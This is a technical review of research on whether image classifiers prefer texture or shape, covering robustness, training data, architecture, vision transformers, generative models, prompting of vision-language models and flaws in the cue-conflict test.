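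Shape bias did not predict robustness to corruption across the whole set. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21% and classified 41.1% of corrupted images correctly. A newer training recipe lowered shape bias to 17% but raised accuracy on corrupted images to 50.0%. One of the strongest forms of adversarial training produced a shape bias of 72% but an accuracy of 28.8%. Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave the highest accuracy, 59.5%, with a shape bias of 52%.

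The claim about accuracy had less support. Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no major exceptions. This correlation doesn't prove that a preference for shape lowers accuracy. Adversarial training, for instance, may raise shape bias and reduce accuracy for separate reasons.

Among the networks without adversarial training, those with a higher shape bias still tended to do better on sketches, renditions and stylized images. Gavrikov and Keuper find this unsurprising, because such pictures lack the textures of photographs. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias near 50% did best on these pictures and against adversarial attacks, so a higher shape bias was not always better.

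Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, found a similar split. They trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, using one of 39 augmentations each time. As shape bias increased, accuracy usually rose on sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, but fell on noisy and blurred pictures. The rise is partly due to overlap between the measures, because the style tests include the cue-conflict images used to calculate shape bias. That overlap doesn't explain the fall on noisy and blurred pictures, which is the opposite of what the 2018 claim predicts.

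### Newer methods that raise both

Several studies from 2025 report that shape bias and robustness increase together. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness* (2025) applies stylized training to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. All the networks trained this way had a higher shape bias than the ordinary one. Since style transfer was also the augmentation, the study cannot show whether robustness improved because of the shape bias or the augmentation itself.

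Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one CLIP model through training. Its texture bias and its sensitivity to noise both peaked early and then declined, with a correlation of 0.62. But the model also became more accurate over that period, and many properties that improve with training will correlate even if they don't affect each other.

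The strongest recent evidence for a connection comes from a method by Lu and colleagues. Training starts with blurred pictures that have weak colours and no faint detail, as a newborn might see them, and the pictures gradually become clearer. On ecoset, a dataset of 1.5 million images, one version raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 70% and its accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. Another version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. Networks trained this way were also about twice as accurate as ordinary ones on strongly noisy or blurred pictures.

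But these networks were trained on degraded images, which may have made them robust directly rather than through shape bias. When Lu and colleagues simulated only the development of sharpness, shape bias rose only from 34% to 41%, but the network was still more robust to some kinds of blur. Simulating only the development of contrast sensitivity raised shape bias to 73% and produced most of the gain in robustness. This result is compatible with the 2018 explanation, but it is equally compatible with contrast-limited images being a good augmentation that also happens to favour shape.

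The way a study measures the use of shape may also matter. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) compares scores from images with conflicting cues with scores from cues presented separately. The separate-cue scores correlated strongly with average robustness to corruption, but conflict scores from the paper's own images could not predict how well networks would perform when coarse detail was removed. How well a network uses each cue separately may therefore be a better predictor of robustness than which cue it follows when cues conflict.

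The original explanation is still common. *ODF-Net* (2026), a paper on recognising damaged images, cites the 2018 study for the idea that stylized training shifts networks towards shape and improves robustness. Both effects are real, at least when the training set also includes ordinary photographs. But the evidence does not support the idea that the shift towards shape causes the robustness, because outlines produced the shift without improving robustness, and other augmentations improved robustness more while producing less of a shift. The claim about accuracy is even weaker, since it rests on Shape-ResNet, whose shape bias was no higher than that of an ordinary ResNet-50.

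## Where the preference for texture comes from: data, training or architecture

ResNet-50 relies on texture after training on ordinary photographs and on shape after training on stylized ones, so its architecture does not force either preference. Researchers disagree about why texture is the default. Some attribute it to data and training, since texture predicts the class well in ImageNet photographs and standard training methods make it even more useful. Others attribute it to the architecture. A CNN's small filters detect local patterns more easily than the layout of a whole object, so in their view a CNN will rely on texture whenever texture is enough to classify the image. The experiments mostly support data and training as the cause, but architecture also has some effect.

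### Can a CNN learn shape as easily as texture?

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether shape is harder than texture for a CNN to learn. They used images whose shape and texture conflict, and trained some AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to classify the shape and others to classify the texture. If convolution favoured texture, the texture-trained networks should have learned faster or from fewer images.

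The fairest of their three tests used Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Both come from the same alphabet, so neither is harder to name in principle. The two networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less training to learn the large letter than the small one.

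So these CNNs can learn shape when the labels require it. In photographs, though, shape and texture usually indicate the same class, and a network can do well with either. Hermann and colleagues therefore changed one part of ordinary ImageNet training at a time.

### Cropping, colour, blur and noise

Standard training cuts a random part out of each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and resizes it to a fixed size. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but little of the outline, which makes fur the more dependable cue. When Hermann and colleagues used crops from the centre of the picture instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and by about 5 to 9 points in three other CNNs. However, accuracy on ImageNet fell, from 76.6% to 70.7% for ResNet-50.

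They then went back to random crops and altered half of the training images in one of six ways. All figures are percentages, and the shape and texture answers are shares of the cue-conflict images.

| Alteration | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| Rotation by quarter turns | 19.4 | 10.8 | 45.1 | 75.7 |
| Blanking out a rectangle | 21.4 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 76.9 |
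| Edge filter | 24.8 | 12.8 | 38.9 | 71.2 |
| Blur | 25.2 | 14.1 | 41.7 | 75.8 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| Noise | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 75.6 |

Noise, blur and colour distortion probably increase shape bias in the same way as stylization, by making texture a less reliable cue. Rotation leaves the texture intact and does not increase shape bias.

The effects add up. Combining colour distortion, blur and noise with crops that kept at least 64% of the picture brought shape bias to 48.7%. Altering three quarters of the images instead of half raised it to 55.2%, and training three times as long raised it to 62.2%. The last network classified 38.3% of the cue-conflict images by their shape, more than three times as many as the ordinary network, so its shape bias did not rise only because it got worse at textures. It was also more accurate on sketches (30.5% against 22.4%)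 and on Stylized-ImageNet (14.9% against 7.7%), but its ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.5 points to 71.1%.

A network trained on stylized images has an even higher shape bias, but those images look like paintings and are further from what people ordinarily see than poorly lit or out-of-focus objects are. Hermann and colleagues suggest that CNNs may differ from people largely because of the images they are trained on.

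### Are the labels to blame?

ImageNet's labels could also encourage a preference for texture. Many dog breeds have similar shapes, so a network may need to use texture to tell them apart. If the labels were the main cause, networks trained without them should prefer texture less.

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with several methods that use no labels, then kept its filters fixed and trained a classifier on top. A ResNet-50 trained with labels had a shape bias of 21.9%. Shape bias was higher for networks trained to tell how far a picture had been rotated (32.3%), trained alongside an image generator (31.9%), or trained with SimCLR, which learns to match altered copies of the same picture (37.0%). It was lower, at 14.4%, for an older method that also matches altered copies.

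SimCLR's advantage came from the alterations to its training images, which include colour distortion and blur. An ordinary labelled network trained on the same altered images scored 40.4%, slightly more than SimCLR. The rotation network scored higher than the labelled network almost entirely because it classified fewer images by texture. It classified 14.2% of the images by shape, compared with 13.5% for the labelled network. Labels may contribute to the preference for texture, but removing them does little to improve the recognition of shape.

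### Shape information that the network doesn't use

Hermann and colleagues tested whether networks detect shapes even when their answers don't reflect them. They recorded the internal responses of ordinary ImageNet networks to cue-conflict images, then trained simple linear classifiers to identify either the shape or the texture from those responses. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

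The classifiers identified shape correctly in 77.9% of cases and texture in 65.6% when using the output of AlexNet's convolutional layers. They identified shape in 66.2% of cases and texture in 80.9% when using the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. Shape accuracy then fell in the final layers of both networks, so much of the preference for texture seems to arise late, when the network turns what it has detected into an answer.

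This result counts against the architectural explanation, at least in the form that convolution cannot pick up shape. But a classifier trained on cue-conflict images may find information that the network doesn't use. It may also succeed by relying on local contours, such as a cat's ear, so the result doesn't show that either network represents how the parts of a whole object are arranged.

### Varying how well texture predicts the label

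If a network prefers texture because texture predicts the label, then weakening that link should weaken the preference by degrees. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested this by adding artificial textures to images and controlling how often the texture matched the class. Call that share *p*. With *K* classes, the texture carries this much information about the label, in bits:

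information = log₂ *K* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ [(1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1)]

For ten classes, this is zero when *p* is 10%, because the match is then pure chance, and 3.32 bits when *p* is 100%.

One of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a faint texture laid over each picture. They trained a simple classifier on each of seven image representations, from raw pixels to ResNets, vision transformers and CLIP, without changing the representations themselves. The table gives the averages in percent. "Matched accuracy" is for test images where texture and class are linked as they were in training, and the last two columns are for images whose texture belongs to another class.

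| *p* | Information (bits) | Matched accuracy | Correct despite conflict | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 4.9 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 72.0 | 55.2 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 84.0 | 50.8 | 18.3 |
| 75% | 1.72 | 91.3 | 44.9 | 29.3 |
| 100% | 3.32 | 100.0 | 11.4 | 85.5 |

The better the texture predicted the class, the more the classifiers relied on it, with the steepest change between 75% and 100%. Using the object as well improves a classifier's accuracy only when the texture is sometimes wrong.

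Lowering image quality did not help by itself. When the images were degraded but the texture still matched the class every time, only 5.6% of the conflicting images were classified correctly. This seems at odds with the gains that Lu and colleagues got from training on blurred and low-contrast images. A likely explanation is that low contrast removes much of the fine texture in ordinary photographs, while the artificial textures survived the degradation and still predicted the class perfectly.

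Architecture also mattered, though not consistently. With four simple shapes and four textures, a small CNN and a small vision transformer both learned to follow the texture, and each was right on only about 4 to 6% of images where shape and texture conflicted. On handwritten digits, a small attention-based network was less easily misled than a small CNN, but both depended heavily on the training data. After training with a texture that always matched the digit, the CNN was right on 3.2% of conflicting images and the attention-based network on 48.0%. When the early textures matched only a quarter of the time, the scores were 63.3% and 95.4%, even though both networks then had a round of training with misleading textures.

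The benefit of training with unreliable textures did not last. Park and colleagues also trained a small CNN and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch. After training on data in which texture matched only by chance, the two were right on an average of 30.5% of conflicting images. This fell to 4.7% after one pass through data in which texture was highly predictive, and to zero after 48 passes. Shape-ResNet similarly lost its shape bias when Geirhos and colleagues trained it further on photographs.

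The textures in these experiments are artificial and predict the class more reliably than anything in ordinary photographs does. The experiments show that a cue's reliability can determine whether a network follows it, but not that texture in ImageNet is reliable enough to explain all of ResNet-50's preference.

### The argument that more data will not help

Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that the preference for texture comes from architecture. On this account, the filters of a CNN respond to small areas and so favour local statistics, while pooling, which summarises neighbouring responses, discards the exact positions that define a global shape. More data or augmentation may change the network's answers, but in Kayyam's view the mechanism stays the same and the preference for texture returns when conditions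 change.

Kayyam's experiment is deliberately simple. The images are 28 by 28 pixels and show either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at random sizes and positions. During training the pairing never varies, so shape alone or texture alone is enough to classify every image. Kayyam trained four kinds of network on 5,000 images, without augmentation, ten times for each condition:

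- a CNN
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an older design in which every unit sees every pixel and nothing marks two pixels as neighbours
- a vision transformer
- a sparse CNN, which allows only a few units to respond strongly at once

All four networks classified new images of the same kind almost perfectly. When Kayyam swapped the textures, so that squares had dots and circles had stripes, accuracy collapsed because the networks followed the texture. They were also more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam found the same pattern in textured versions of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

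The sparse CNN followed shape more often than the ordinary one trained on the same data with the same objective. Kayyam takes this as proof that changing the architecture can shift the preference, but not as a solution, because the improvement disappeared on the digits and clothing. The proposed remedies are more radical designs, such as networks that represent how parts relate to a whole or feed information back from later layers to earlier ones.

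The experiment is weak evidence that convolution causes the preference for texture, because the MLP, which has no small filters or pooling, showed the same preference. The simplest explanation is that texture was the easier cue in these images. A circle covers about 79% of a square of the same width, so the two shapes differ only at the corners, or by about 31 pixels for an object 12 pixels wide, while stripes and dots can differ all over the object.

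The texture-only test has a similar problem. Kayyam filled the whole image with the texture to avoid giving away the shape. The network therefore saw more of the texture than in any training image, an advantage that the shape-only images didn't have.

The experiment also didn't test whether better data would help, since shape and texture went together in every training image. Park and colleagues came closer to testing this with their four shapes and four textures. Their small CNN was right on 5.6% of conflicting images after ordinary training and on 81.2% after a first phase with random textures. On CIFAR-10, the advantage vanished when further training used data that made texture highly predictive again. Kayyam could cite this as a sign that the advantage tends to vanish with further training, but both networks in that experiment were CNNs, so it doesn't show that another architecture would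 have resisted relying on texture.

### Changing the architecture and leaving the data alone

The more direct approach is to change part of a network and train it on the same images. Hermann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version that replaced every convolution with local attention, which weighs nearby positions by their content instead of applying a fixed filter. Shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention, so replacing convolution made little difference. But the attention covered only a small neighbourhood, so the comparison doesn't rule out that attention over a larger area would have increased shape bias.

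They also tested three networks modelled on the primate visual system, whose shape biases were 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. The highest-scoring network had recurrent connections, one of the features Kayyam recommends. However, the network that scored 20.3% matched brain data best overall, so resemblance to the brain did not reliably bring a preference for shape.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tried a change that needs almost no training. Max-pooling slides a small window over the grid of filter responses and keeps the largest value. Dilation spreads out the positions in the window. A window of 3 by 3 with a dilation of 2 still reads nine values, but from an area of 5 by 5. Sawada and colleagues made this change in a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, left all its filters as they were, and trained only the last layer on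 each of six small datasets. They also tested a network from earlier work that had spread-out filters and had trained on ImageNet in that form. The results are accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Dilated pooling | Dilated filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Anime faces | 70.8 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| Traffic signs | 84.7 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
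| Textures | 46.6 | 42.9 | 46.8 |
| Dog breeds | 71.5 | 58.7 | 45.0 |

Sawada and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift from texture to shape. But with dilated pooling, the network recognized only about seven more silhouettes out of 1,400, and its accuracy on sketches fell. The losses on textures and dog breeds suggest that it used fine detail less well, but not necessarily that it used shape more. Its fixed filters were also receiving responses unlike those they had learned from, which could itself have reduced accuracy.

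The network with dilated filters is better evidence, since it improved on all four datasets with clear outlines. But it lost 26.5 points on dog breeds and none on textures, which does not fit a simple trade of texture for shape. Sawada and colleagues did not test either network on cue-conflict images, so it is unknown whether the networks' preference changed.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers were a natural test of the architectural explanation, since even their first layer can combine information from distant parts of an image. In 2021 several groups reported that these models had a higher shape bias than CNNs.

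Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size. With both trained on ImageNet, DeiT-S had the higher shape bias. But transformers of this kind usually train with heavy augmentation, which can raise shape bias by itself. Naseer and colleagues also trained DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet without augmentation. This version had a shape bias of 93% but only 52.5% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%.

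To recover some of that accuracy, they gave the transformer two outputs, one for ordinary classification and one trained to match the stylized ResNet-50. The ordinary output had 75.3% accuracy and a shape bias of 39%, while the other had 67.7% accuracy and a shape bias of 47%. A single network can therefore have outputs with different shape biases, although the difference here was only 8 percentage points.

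Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) matched the training data more closely in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* They trained both their transformers and their ResNet on a larger version of ImageNet and then on the usual one, and the transformers still had the higher shape bias. Further training with altered images, including noise, blur and colour distortion, raised the shape bias of both. But the ResNet's mistakes became less like people's, so a higher shape bias doesn't necessarily make a network more human-like.

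A transformer's patch size also matters. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that models with 32-by-32-pixel patches named the shape in cue-conflict images more often than models with 16-by-16 patches, although smaller patches usually give better accuracy. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) found the same advantage for large patches on Stylized-ImageNet. A larger patch may keep more of a contour in one piece.

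*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared vision transformers with ConvNeXt, a CNN. The transformers had a higher shape bias when trained on labels, but the gap was marginal with CLIP's training. Both architectures preferred texture less when trained with CLIP than when trained on labels.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models trained on one million to about a billion images. Larger datasets improved accuracy on distorted images more than any change of architecture did. Most transformers had a higher shape bias than standard CNNs, but shape bias also rose steadily with the strength of adversarial training across five networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture.

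Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and one on Stylized-ImageNet, agreed much less on which images they got wrong than ResNet-50 and VGG-16 did after training on the same photographs. This favours data as the cause, since models that learn from the same images may find the same shortcuts. Architecture did matter in an extreme case, where ResNet-50's errors resembled those of a vision transformer more than those of a BagNet restricted to 9×9-pixel patches.

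### Very large models and image generators

By 2023 some models had come close to the human score or passed it. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes ViT-22B, then the largest vision transformer, which was trained on about 4 billion images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested three text-to-image models, which can classify an image if researchers check which class name best accounts for it.

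*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports measurements on joint energy-based models, which learn both to classify images and to estimate how probable an image is. Researchers can vary the weight given to each aim.

| Observer | Training | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 22% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | web images and captions | about 60% |
| Best joint energy-based models | classifying and modelling images | nearly 70% |
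| ViT-22B | labels, about 4 billion images | 87% |
| Parti | making images from text | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion | making images from text | 93% |
| Imagen | making images from text | 99% |
| People | | 96% |

Because ViT-22B differs from ResNet-50 in size, data and architecture, its score doesn't show which of these is responsible. The three generators scored higher than ViT-22B with fewer parameters and less data, so scale is evidently not the only way to produce a preference for shape.

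The training objective probably affects the preference for texture. A classifier can rely on any cue sufficient to identify the class, while a generator has to model the whole image, including where everything is. This is consistent with the results for joint energy-based models, whose shape bias rose steadily as the generative objective was given more weight, until the model no longer learned to classify and the score became unreliable.

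Noise may also explain some of the generators' shape bias. Imagen and Stable Diffusion learn by removing noise from pictures, and noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias more than any other single alteration. But noise can't be the full explanation, because Parti works differently and still reached a shape bias of 92%. Generators also often work on reduced versions of a picture, which lack fine texture, and this may contribute. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) finds that filtering out fine detail brings models' answers closer to people's.

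These results don't fit the claim that texture bias is inherent in deep networks, but Kayyam's narrower claim concerns only feedforward CNNs, and the highest scores belong to transformers and to generators that combine convolution with attention. For plain CNNs, the evidence against a strict architectural explanation is still ResNet-50, whose shape bias ranged from 14% to 81% depending on how it was trained. That evidence is compatible with a weaker explanation, in which convolution makes a network somewhat more likely to use texture when both texture and shape would work.

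In the abstract of *Position* (2026), Kayyam argues that apparent shape bias usually reflects local fragments of an object. If so, a high score is weak evidence that a network uses global shape. The score can't settle this, because a network that recognises a cat by the contour of one ear gets full credit for shape. Kim and colleagues point out that the score also doesn't show how many images a model recognised by either cue. Burgert and colleagues question the premise of the debate, because their tests found that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and instead rely on local shape, though less so with modern training.

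### Changing the preference with a prompt

Vision-language models join an image encoder to a large language model to answer questions about pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of them on cue-conflict images, prompting them to choose which of the 16 categories best described each image. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Among the models that could also write a short description of each image, average shape bias was slightly higher on that task, at 63.9% against 61.6%.

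Many of these models use CLIP ViT-L/14 as their encoder, so a score around 60% is unsurprising. But the language model also affects the score. The complete models scored from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher than their own encoders. In three models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined more closely, the final answer was nearly always confident, and the losing cue had almost no influence. For one of these models, the shape and the texture were the two most likely answers in only 17.7% of cases. The encoder had evidently supplied information about both cues, and the language model had suppressed one.

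The wording of a prompt can therefore influence whether a model chooses shape or texture. Asking for the shape changed little, perhaps because the models already favoured it, while asking for the texture had more effect. Gavrikov and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the scores of earlier ones as feedback. Prompts could lower the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 to 49% or raise it to 72%, with little change in the share of images on which the model named either cue. A version with a larger language model was no easier to steer.

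People respond to instructions in a similar way. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape, but the participants still had a shape bias of about 70%.

The search for prompts used the same images as the final test, so the range may be narrower on new images. The models, including GPT-4V and the first Gemini, date from 2024 or earlier, and newer chat models may behave differently. Still, changing the wording of the question moved InternVL-Chat's score by 23 points with no change to its weights or the images, about twice the gain ResNet-50 got from training on noisy photographs.

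## Faults found in the cue-conflict test, and a rebuilt version

Most of the evidence that CNNs prefer texture comes from cue-conflict images, and critics have found faults in the images, the procedure for human participants and the score. The best-supported objection is that style transfer puts the texture on the background as well as the object. When researchers removed the background texture, shape bias rose across a set of 86 networks. ResNet-50 shows no preference for texture on REFINED-BIAS, a rebuilt test from 2026, though the test's choice of classes may explain part of that result.

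### Textures that contain shapes

The test relies on style transfer taking only the shape from one picture and only the texture from the other. Burgert and colleagues object that the transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of contour. One of their examples is a boat with the texture of chairs. A network that classifies it as a chair may have recognised part of a chair by its outline. This is likely in the original test, because many of its textures for man-made objects came from photographs crowded with copies of the object.

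Kim and colleagues looked for such leaks by comparing networks' accuracy on each class across several kinds of image. Recognition of shapes in cue-conflict images mainly followed accuracy on edge drawings, which show local contours. If style transfer preserved an object's whole shape, recognition should have followed accuracy on silhouettes. Recognition of textures in the cue-conflict images was also partly correlated with accuracy on the shape images.

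This matters most for the claim that CNNs rely on texture in the strict sense of a repeating surface pattern. It matters less for the broader claim that they use local details more than the shape of the whole object, because a piece of a chair's outline is also a local detail.

An answer that matches the shape is equally ambiguous, because a network can ignore texture without using the whole shape. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested this by asking for the odd one out of three images. Each set had an ordinary photograph and two scrambled versions that kept its local patterns but not its layout. A network's choice was the image whose final-layer responses differed most from those to the other two. People scored 85.5% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 69.4%, compared with 33% for guessing. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet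 scored only 52.6%, although it had the highest shape bias of the networks compared.

The network may have scored low partly because it was trained on stylized photographs and ordinary ones were unfamiliar to it. The task also measures how differently a network responds to images, not whether it can name the object. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network with a high shape bias captures an object's overall layout well.

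### Texture behind the object

In a cue-conflict image that combines an airplane's shape with a clock's texture, the texture also fills the sky. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture in tests of CNNs, which combine evidence from across the image.

Suppose a network adds up evidence from 100 patches, as a BagNet does. Every patch with the texture gives 1 unit of evidence for the texture's class, and the 20 patches along the object's outline also give 3 units each for the shape's class. If the texture fills the whole picture, the network picks the texture's class by 100 units to 60. If the object covers only 40 patches and the rest of the picture is white, the same network picks the shape's class by 60 units to 40.

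Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested the effect by gradually fading the background of the original cue-conflict images to white. They wanted the test to resemble experiments with children, in which the texture stays inside the object. Following the procedure of those experiments, they showed each network an image and two possible matches, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. They counted as the network's choice the match whose responses in the next-to-last layer were more similar to those for the first image.

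An ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape match in only 2% of trials when the background was textured, but chose shape slightly more often than texture when the background was white. The vision transformers, including CLIP, chose shape in about 70 to 80% of trials with the white background.

An untrained ResNet-50 also showed a shape bias, which points to a weakness in the procedure. The image and its shape match had the same outline in the same place, so even without training, a network could rate them as similar. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions. The networks' shape bias became more variable but stayed above 50% at every object size. The networks trained with labels showed a similar pattern when they had to name the images, as the 2018 test required.

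An appendix to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to 86 networks. Doshi and colleagues used a version of shape bias that accounts for how accurately each network recognises shapes. Removing the texture outside the object raised the scores consistently and substantially, by about as much as training on stylized images raises them on the original test. They conclude that a score can rise only because the texture is weaker, even if the network represents shape no better than before.

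A white background weakens the texture, but it also gives the object a clean outline, so some of the rise may come from shapes being easier to see. And the background cannot explain the difference between networks and people, because people saw the same fully textured images in 2018 and still preferred shape.

A white background did not always reverse the preference. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with textures on a white background, CNNs still preferred texture, though less strongly. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference to how the images were made. Filling a silhouette with a piece of another photograph erases the details inside the outline and can add recognisable parts of the other object. Background texture therefore probably explains much of the strength of ResNet-50's preference, but not necessarily all of it.

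### Hard images and icons that show shapes

Geirhos and colleagues checked that networks could classify the source pictures, but not that anyone could still recognise both cues after style transfer. In some of the resulting images, one cue overwhelms the other. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard made unrecognisable by elephant skin and a bear hidden by a clock texture.

They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The answers were right for 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. Kim and colleagues also measured how far the raters agreed with one another, using Fleiss' kappa:

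kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If chance agreement is about 6%, as it would be with 16 equally common answers, two raters gave the same answer for about 74% of the shapes and 34% of the textures.

People may have favoured shape in 2018 partly because they could not recognise the texture. If someone recognises 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures, independently of each other, and picks at random when they recognise both, they would name the shape on 62% of the images and the texture on 26%. This gives a shape bias of 71% without any preference for shape. The participants in 2018 had a shape bias of 95.9%, so unclear textures could explain much of that figure but probably not all of it.

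The response screen may have added to participants' preference for shape. Participants clicked on one of 16 icons, and both Burgert and colleagues and Tartaglini and colleagues point out that these icons showed the objects' shapes. Someone who noticed both a cat's outline and elephant skin would find an icon that looked like the outline but none that looked like the skin. The control experiment in which people tried to name the texture used the same kind of screen, so it does not settle whether the icons influenced the answers.

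Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with an alphabetical grid of words in their experiment. But they did not show cue-conflict images, so their results do not measure how much the icons mattered in 2018. The objection also applies only to people, so it might explain part of the gap between people and networks, but it can't explain why networks gave so many texture answers.

### What the ratio hides

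Shape bias ignores answers that match neither cue, which is why Kim and colleagues' two example networks, one with 8% shape and 2% texture answers and the other with 80% and 20%, get the same score. On the 1,200 images in the test, their answers would be:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 24 | 1,080 | 96 / 120 = 80% |
| Second | 960 | 240 | 0 | 960 / 1,200 = 80% |

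The second network recognises ten times as many shapes and ten times as many textures. The first network's score is also less certain because it depends on only 120 answers. Its standard error is about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the second.

The ratio can even rise as a network gets worse. If the second network deteriorated until it gave 600 shape answers and 60 texture answers, its shape bias would rise from 80% to 91%. When Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2, the networks became less accurate on ImageNet, but their shape bias on cue-conflict images increased.

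Researchers can easily correct this fault without new images by reporting the two kinds of answer separately, as Hermann and colleagues did in their 2019 study of training methods.

### Sixteen answers instead of a thousand

A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 classes, but the test counts only those that belong to its 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues argue that this credits networks with recognising cues they missed.

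With all labels allowed, the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested named the shape on an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%. Restricting the labels raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Most of the shapes that the test counted as recognised were therefore not the networks' first choice among all labels.

The restriction's effect on the ratio depends on the network. ResNet-50's texture preference was 78% with the restriction and 81 to 82% without it, so removing the restriction slightly strengthens the 2018 conclusion. For one strongly adversarially trained ResNet-50, removing it raised shape bias from 74% to 90%.

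The restriction also makes it possible to compare networks fairly with people, who had to choose among the same 16 categories. It isn't needed when comparing networks with each other, and the full set of labels then shows more accurately what each network would normally answer.

The test is also limited to images of everyday objects. Burgert and colleagues point out that it can't easily be extended to tasks such as classifying flowers or medical scans, and that it ignores colour as a separate cue.

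### REFINED-BIAS: one cue per image

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS to correct these faults together. It uses separate images for shape and texture instead of combining both cues in one picture. It has 20 classes, each made up of one or more ImageNet classes. Ten have a distinctive shape, such as clock, hourglass and iPod, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. Each class has 300 images, ten from ImageNet and the rest from the web, for a total of 6,000.

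To make a shape image, Kim and colleagues use a segmentation model to find the object, blur its interior to suppress the texture, and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, without touching its outline, and rearrange them. These steps do not remove colour. People then inspected the images and discarded poor ones, but the main conclusions were the same without this check.

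A separate group of 66 raters recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. Kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, so these images are much clearer than the cue-conflict images.

The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking of labels. A first place counts as 1, a second place as 1/2 and a hundredth place as 1/100. The average over all *N* images for a cue is the network's sensitivity to that cue:

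sensitivity = (1/*N*) × (1/rank on image 1 + … + 1/rank on image *N*)

texture preference = texture sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

Suppose a network sees four shape images and ranks the correct class 1st, 2nd, 10th and 100th. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.01)/4, or 0.40. If the ranks on four texture images are 1, 1, 2 and 4, its texture sensitivity is 0.69 and its texture preference is 0.69/(0.69 + 0.40), or 63%. Unlike shape bias, the two sensitivities show how well the network does with each cue.

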